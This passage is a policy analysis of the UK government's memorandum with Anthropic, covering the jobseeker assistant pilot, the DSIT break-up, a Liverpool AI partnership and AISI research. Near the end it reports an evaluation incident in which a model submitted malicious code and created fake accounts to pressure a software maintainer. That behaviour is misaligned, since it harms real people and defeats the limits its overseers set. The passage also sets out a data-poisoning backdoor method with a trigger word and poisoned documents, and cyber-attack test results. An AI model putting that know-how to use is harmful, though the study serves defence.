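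The timing is odd because DSIT had announced the pilot only seven weeks earlier, when it had not yet started. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*, a news story from the day of the announcement, described it as "expected to begin later this year". The joint team could in theory have started in February and nearly finished by mid-March, but that would be very fast for a service that gives personal advice to unemployed people.

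Murray may have meant GOV.UK Chat, though the timing makes this doubtful. Government Digital Service (GDS) staff called the chatbot "an AI assistant for GOV.UK", it ran on Claude, and the MP's three measures suit a service that answers questions. But on the day of Murray's answer, GDS staff published their lessons from the chatbot's two pilots and described both as complete. A week earlier, Baroness Lloyd had told the Lords that the latest pilot took place in October 2025. GDS already had an accuracy figure for the chatbot by March, so Murray had no need to promise one. GDS also opened the chatbot to every user of the GOV.UK App ten days after Murray's answer, which would be odd if it were still evaluating the concept.

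He most likely meant an early prototype of the jobseeker assistant. The tender had allowed six to twelve months to build one, starting on 1 October 2025. If the team started on time, it would have reached the six-month point two weeks after Murray's answer. "Concept" is also a natural word for a prototype. In February Lloyd had said that pilots with AI companies run "in controlled environments", with information security teams and data protection officers overseeing them. That sounds more like a test with a small, chosen group than a public trial.

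On this account, two tests were planned, a small one in early 2026 and the larger one announced in January, and Murray's word "pilot" referred to the first. The account is weakest on the start date, which DSIT never published. If Anthropic's engineers arrived only in January, they had about two months to build something and test it with people. They could have done that with a rough prototype, but the results would be weak evidence about a finished service.

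GDS staff wrote in the post that, alongside the chatbot, they were "continuing to experiment with agentic AI", using it "to help get things done on the user's behalf". This is more ambitious than the advice and directions to other services promised in the January announcements. Either GDS was testing a more active assistant than the one ministers had described, or it was also running other agentic experiments.

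It matters who the testers were. GDS staff pretending to be jobseekers would soon find broken links and confusing questions, but they could not show whether someone who had been out of work for eight years would trust the advice or act on it.

### The silence after March

In its March post, GDS promised that "all this work", including the agentic experiments, would be tracked in the Roadmap for modern digital government. Ministers had launched the roadmap, a plan for digital services up to 2030, in January.

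The UK Government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) for January to March covers the period in which Murray's pilot was running, but it does not mention the assistant. It records another pilot in the GOV.UK App, of local council services, as completed in March. It also lists a change of plan, the decision not to publish separate guidance on buying AI responsibly. A reader would expect a report like this to mention a national AI assistant, particularly after GDS's promise.

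The omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because the plan "doesn't capture everything happening across the public sector". The UK Government's *What the roadmap is* includes that caveat, and also says that a new careers service will help people understand their skills and find or change jobs. The page does not connect this service to the assistant. The service could include the assistant or make it unnecessary.

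Other documents from the middle of the year are no more helpful. In June, the Government Digital Service (GDS) reviewed the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a set of AI projects across government. GDS wrote in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) that departments could run pilots well enough, but that expanding them had been "slow and resource intensive". Teams had struggled with procurement, with data that was not ready and with showing early on that their tools were worth having. GDS therefore planned to back fewer, larger projects, such as AI tutoring in schools and diagnostic tools in the NHS.

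That change could help or hurt the assistant. A service for everyone who uses GOV.UK is as large as anything on GDS's list, but in 2026 the assistant was one more experiment that needed specialist staff, and GDS had just concluded that it was spreading such support too thinly.

*Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (Trendall, 2026) reviewed the roadmap's main promises in July, with updates from government spokespeople. It covers AI projects from planning to probation but leaves out the assistant. This is probably because the assistant was not one of the roadmap's commitments, so its absence is weak evidence that the project had stalled.

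In September an opposition MP asked about training work coaches, the jobcentre staff who advise claimants, to help workers who might lose their jobs to AI. Andrew Western, the employment minister, replied in UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026) that the coaches would help displaced workers find new jobs. He also described £187 million of spending on digital and AI learning, and free AI training for every adult. Because the question was about coaches, he had no special reason to discuss the experimental GOV.UK assistant. Any national version of the assistant would have to work alongside the coaches, though, and neither DSIT nor Anthropic had explained in January how it would.

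Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government bodies, including the Government Digital Service (GDS), also publish records of how they use algorithms. The GDS record for GOV.UK Chat cannot serve as a record for the jobseeker assistant. Readers of such a record would want to know what the assistant stores, which services it can reach and when it hands over to a human.

GDS opened GOV.UK Chat to all app users for seven weeks without publicity, so a small trial of the jobseeker assistant could easily have escaped notice. A large public pilot would be much harder to miss, because thousands of jobseekers would have seen it and ministers would have had a reason to mention it. The larger pilot therefore had probably not taken place by early December 2026.

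The missing evaluation is harder to excuse. GDS published its findings from the chatbot's app pilot about four months after it ended. At the same pace, GDS would have reported on the assistant by early autumn. The Action Plan's method also depends on publication, because other departments can't learn from results they never see. Murray's wording leaves open the possibility that the final report exists but hasn't been released outside government.

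### The contract's end date

The tender set the contract to end on 1 October 2026, with an option to extend it to 1 April 2027. No extension appears on the public record. But DSIT had not published an award notice by March either, so the lack of an extension notice is only weak evidence that the contract was not extended.

If the contract ended on time, Anthropic's engineers have presumably left GDS, and the civil servants either are maintaining the prototype themselves, which was the stated goal, or have put it aside. If ministers used the extension, the joint team has until the spring. The contract may also have started late, around the January announcement, in which case a twelve-month term would end in January 2027 without any extension.

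The national timetable is tight in every case, because the UK government had given late 2027 as the earliest date for a rollout. Ten months passed between DSIT's first notice to suppliers and its announcement of Anthropic for the free pilot, and a paid national contract would probably take at least as long. To keep to late 2027, the government would need to start looking for suppliers by early 2027, and bidders would reasonably want to see the pilot's results first.

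### What happened to DSIT

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. He began reorganising government on his first full day in office, as Johnstone (2026) reported in *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'*. The changes affected DSIT most. It was briefly unclear where GDS would go, a question Civil Service World raised in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

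According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, GDS moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Burnham also created a separate Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which was to include an AI Taskforce supported by a prime ministerial adviser. Science and innovation moved to an enlarged business department.

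The government argued that technology is part of every policy area and so does not need its own department. On AI, ministers argued for more central control. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* quoted Angela Smith, who spoke for the government in the Lords, saying the scale of AI's advance "requires a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre". Kanishka Narayan moved to the Cabinet Office as AI minister and now attends cabinet, so AI is represented at a more senior level than when he was a junior minister at DSIT.

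Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, called the break-up a mistake. New departments take time to work properly, and Dunlop thought DSIT had just got through the hard part. Reorganisations can also cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. The objection most relevant to the assistant is that the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, "neither of which will host GDS". Dunlop also doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its use, since GDS had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

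Some of the other criticism came from people with a stake in the matter. Tom Skinner, who warned of "national self-harm", had been a special adviser at DSIT, and the consultant who told Computer Weekly that technology was being "deprioritised" works with the industry. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described expert reaction as divided. There is a real case for the new arrangement, because a minister in the Cabinet Office can press every department to adopt AI, which DSIT found difficult.

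Dunlop's objection seems stronger for this project. The assistant needs GDS to build it, AI policy officials to support it and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs jobcentres, to use it. Before July, GDS and the AI policy officials had the same secretary of state, but all three groups are now in different departments. Murray has also moved to DCMS, the new home of GDS, but as minister for creative industries, media and online safety, and it is unclear who will publish his "final reporting".

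The handover was also slow. In August, Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, was still asking for confirmation of where individual DSIT teams would go (*Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, Civil Service World, 2026). Three days earlier, she had warned that the receiving departments might lack the capacity for their new work (*Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, Civil Service World, 2026).

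Burnham publicly scrapped his predecessor's national digital ID scheme in his first week, Ball reported. There was no similar announcement about the assistant, which is slight evidence that it survived the change of government, though a small unpaid pilot can end without an announcement.

### The memorandum without its department

When ministers abolish a department, its contracts normally pass to the department that takes over its work, and the supplier keeps its legal rights. The agreement for the pilot should therefore have followed GDS to DCMS. The memorandum, by contrast, has no legal rights or duties to pass on. Its title names the UK, not DSIT, so Burnham's ministers could treat it as a commitment by the whole government. They could also let it lapse without telling anyone, because it has no end date and no withdrawal procedure.

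The subjects the memorandum covers now belong to different ministers. Online services moved with GDS to DCMS, and safety research moved with AISI to the Cabinet Office. Support for startups falls most naturally to the business department. To review progress on the whole memorandum, Anthropic would have to find someone willing to answer for all three subjects.

On 13 October, nearly three months after the reorganisation, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Murray to ask which minister was responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she noted that DCMS had promised to work with other departments but that nobody had said which of them was in charge. A 400-word memorandum with no deliverables is much easier for departments to overlook than copyright, on which the creative industries had lobbied hard for two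 years.

The working relationship between Anthropic and the UK government has lasted better than the paperwork. On 3 December Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), wrote that AISI "maintains strong relationships" with AI developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing leading models before their release. The next day Pip White, who had supplied Anthropic's quotation for the January announcement, wrote to another committee chair that the company greatly valued its partnership with the UK government. White's letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), gave the work with AISI as an example and did not mention the assistant. The letter was about how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, so AISI was the natural example. The letter does at least show that the partnership did not end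 with DSIT.

### The Liverpool partnership

In November 2026 the government announced a different use of AI to help people into work. *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes a 12-month partnership between the Liverpool City Region and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), the government's team of AI engineers. Narayan and the region's mayor, Steve Rotheram, agreed the partnership on 20 November, and work begins in January 2027.

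The engineers will start with people aged 16 to 24 who are not in education, employment or training, or are at risk of this. They will work day to day inside the region's Combined Authority and its six councils. The work is meant to combine information that different public services already hold, so that local advisers can see earlier who needs help. The Cabinet Office said that trained professionals would "always make the decisions" about a young person's support.

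| | Jobseeker assistant | Liverpool partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Area | National, through GOV.UK | One city region, with possible use elsewhere later |
| Engineers | Anthropic's, with GDS staff | The government's own, with local teams |
| Intended users | People entering or re-entering work | Advisers and young jobseekers |
| Main information used | What users tell the assistant | Records that public services already hold |
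| Who judges what a person needs | The assistant suggests, and the user decides | A trained adviser |
| Position in early December 2026 | A pilot was under way in March, with no published results | Due to start in January 2027 |

The most important difference is the role of the adviser. If a Liverpool tool wrongly suggests that a 17-year-old would suit a warehouse job, an adviser who has met them can ignore it. A person using the jobseeker assistant at home has no adviser to catch the mistake. But advisers are expensive and work limited hours, while the assistant could help someone at midnight who would never make an appointment. Advisers are also a safeguard only if they have time to question the software's suggestions.

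The work in Liverpool raises a privacy problem that mostly doesn't arise with the assistant, because people choose to use the assistant and decide what to tell it. In Liverpool, software might use school or council records to flag a young person as needing support before they have asked for any. Many would welcome an early offer of help, but some would dislike being singled out. The partners have promised to put data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments in place before they use any personal information, and to follow a charter on data and AI that local residents wrote.

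Using government engineers should make the tools less dependent on a single supplier, since the people who understand the code will be civil servants and the tools will be publicly owned. It doesn't remove the dependence entirely, because in-house engineers can still build on a model rented from a company, as GDS did with GOV.UK Chat.

The Cabinet Office presented the partnership as part of its response to the Milburn Report on young people out of work, not as a replacement for the assistant. The two could run side by side with different users, but there is some risk of duplicated work. GDS had complained in June that departments kept repeating one another's work, and i.AI's engineers will soon face questions that the jobseeker team must already have faced, such as how to tell good careers advice from bad. The findings from Murray's pilot would be useful to i.AI's engineers if GDS has shared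 them.

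## What came of the memorandum's other aims

The jobseeker assistant relates only to the memorandum's clause on online public services. DSIT and Anthropic also agreed to continue their security research through AISI, and listed science, startups, the AI supply chain and the Economic Index as topics to explore later. The security research has the longest public record of these aims, although it probably depended least on the memorandum.

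### Security research with AISI

This work began well before February 2025. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, in "voluntary collaboration" with their developers. Since the signing, AISI has done research with Anthropic and tested its models.

A joint study from October 2025 examined data poisoning. Companies train language models on huge amounts of public text, so an attacker can publish web pages designed to teach a model bad behaviour. One such attack creates a backdoor, a phrase that triggers hidden behaviour when it appears in a prompt. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

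Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training models from scratch. The team included researchers from AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They made each poisoned document by taking the opening of an ordinary one and adding a trigger word, followed by several hundred fragments of gibberish. A poisoned model would write normally until the trigger word appeared, then produce nonsense.

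The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every set-up three times, for 72 models in all. They gave the models 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger word, and measured how random the continuations were.

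The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. A hundred documents were too few to poison any of the models reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Anthropic cautioned that the study did not settle whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models, or for more harmful backdoors, such as one that makes a model ignore its safety rules. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and the backdoor has to survive the later stages of training. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* called for more work on defences as models become more capable.

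In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model for its ability to carry out cyber-attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which requires a model to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

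The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, also Anthropic's, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a different simulation, Cooling Tower, which focused on industrial control systems. A month later, a newer version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

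AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulations had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The April result therefore shows that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once inside, but it does not show how the model would perform against a well-defended one.

Nothing in this work clearly resulted from the memorandum. AISI also ran the same cyber tests on OpenAI's models. The poisoning study may have started after the signing, but neither AISI nor Anthropic mentioned the memorandum when they announced the results.

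### The interruption of September 2026

The memorandum's firmest commitment, to continue the research, did not guarantee AISI access to new models. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Only American organisations vetted the model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, but did not address the missing test. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only Washington would be able to review frontier models.

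Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). That policy could also explain the earlier decision about Mythos 5.1. But Jones reported that AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week, so either Washington applied its policy unevenly or the decision about Mythos 5.1 was at least partly Anthropic's own.

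The White House backed down in October. American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

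*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the interruption lasted 17 days, counting from the report of the White House's request. It also points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. The memorandum could not make up for this, because it isn't binding on Anthropic and the American government never signed it.

### The Economic Index

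The memorandum did not create the Economic Index, Anthropic's study of what people use Claude for, which already existed when the two sides signed.

Anthropic produces the Index by having Claude answer set questions about anonymised conversations. It sorts the results by kind of work, using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. For example, a request for a lesson plan on volcanoes might count towards a task listed under teaching, even if it came from a parent.

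In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) added measures covering five subjects:

- the skills of the user and of the AI
- how complex the task is
- how much freedom the user gives Claude
- whether Claude succeeds
- whether the purpose is work, education or personal.

Using Claude to sort conversations makes it practical to study many of them, but Claude is then judging its own success. Until April 2026, the Index did not cover what happened after a conversation ended. That month, Anthropic launched a survey asking users how AI was changing their work. Anthropic (2026) reported the first findings in June, along with usage figures detailed enough to show hourly patterns.

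The data has included separate figures for the UK since September 2025, when Anthropic added a geographical analysis. *Comparing Theoretical and Observed AI Exposure* (Coverdale, 2026) used them to study which British jobs AI affects. Most earlier estimates were theoretical, based on experts' ratings of what AI could do in each occupation. The Index adds evidence of what people ask an AI system to do. It covers only Claude, though, so a job in which most people use ChatGPT could look almost untouched by AI. The American catalogue may also fit some British jobs badly.

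Anthropic publishes the Index data for anyone to download, as Coverdale did, so officials didn't need a memorandum to use it in making policy. A department's use of the Index would therefore be weak evidence of what the memorandum achieved. Data prepared only for the British government would be much better evidence, but the UK figures don't qualify, because Anthropic publishes the same breakdown for about 50 other economies.

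### Science, startups, universities and the supply chain

Anthropic is the main source for what it has done for British startups and universities. In its January 2026 announcement, it said that it had given students at the London School of Economics access to Claude and that its London office was growing. It also named two startups, incident.io and Wordsmith, as examples of British businesses it said it was helping to transform.

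These examples fit the memorandum's aim of supporting startups and universities with Anthropic's tools. But the company presented them as part of its wider investment in Britain and its work with public bodies around the world, and didn't attribute any of them to the memorandum. The aim is also so broad that Anthropic could meet it through ordinary sales, which it had reason to pursue anyway.

The memorandum aimed to advance science by combining Anthropic's technology with British research and data. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, licenses Anthropic's technology, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. That makes ARIA a customer, which falls short of that aim. In September 2026 the government ruled out new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic for about two months because ARIA's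 chair had taken a job at the company.

The supply chain aim met the most difficulty over the year, because of the American cut-off in June. An American company can do little to secure Britain's supply of AI when the US government can stop its exports. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concluded that Britain could not rely on its allies and should fix startup funding and build more of the technology itself.

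### Supplier, research partner and test subject

Anthropic now supplies the British government with the model behind GOV.UK Chat and the jobseeker assistant. It also does research with AISI, which tests its models. A government that relies on Claude for a public service might hesitate to publish bad news about it, and AISI might soften its criticism to keep its access to new models. Anthropic can also use its work with AISI to reassure customers, as it did in January when it wrote that the safeguards it developed with AISI would inform how public bodies use Claude.

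The best evidence that AISI will criticise Anthropic comes from an accident in AISI's own tests. In July 2026 AISI found that models had taken unauthorised actions against real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

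The AI Security Institute (AISI) published an incident report, and in September Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about the incident and similar cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examined how the model's failure to respect its limits had contributed to the incident. Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. AISI published its work even though the incident also exposed weaknesses in its own security.

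It is harder to know whether AISI holds anything back. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from four companies, including Anthropic. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing. There may be good security reasons for not commenting, but outsiders therefore can't compare what AISI tested with what it published.

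AISI's dependence on goodwill is the more serious weakness. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified two gaps in British regulation, the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. A legal right of access would let AISI publish criticism without worrying that the company might withhold its next model.

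Keeping AISI away from the services that government builds with AI would also help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should not lead the introduction of AI in the public sector because doing so would overstretch its technical staff. Staying out of that role would also mean that AISI would not have to judge a service it had promoted. The break-up of DSIT has already put some distance between AISI and GDS.

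Moves between government and Anthropic raise a related concern. On 2 September 2026 it became public that Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, was joining the company. He intended to stay on as chair of ARIA. Two days later Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan that this created "a clear conflict of interest" and described the new job as "a global lobbying role" (the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). In response to the criticism, Anthropic said Clifford would take no part in ARIA matters involving the company, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

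Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September but agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah that officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. For the last two months they added more:

- Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- He was not to use information from ARIA to help the company.
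- ARIA was to agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
- ARIA was to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the rules.

These terms are strict, but they came late. The Next Web objected that until November the chair of a public agency would also be the Anthropic executive who deals with governments. In a letter published by the House of Commons, the business committee asked what criteria officials had used to approve the original arrangement and whether the government would publish its assessment. McDonald described the safeguards to Onwurah in detail but did not explain why officials had thought the agency's chair could keep both jobs. He did ask officials to consider how to strengthen the department's process.

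Clifford's plan, which called for partnerships with AI companies, came out almost 20 months before his new job at Anthropic became public, and there is no evidence that he expected to work there when he wrote it.

The safeguards McDonald described applied to one person for two months. Neither they nor the memorandum covered Anthropic's own overlapping roles. DSIT's later memorandum with Google DeepMind at least mentions conflicts of interest.
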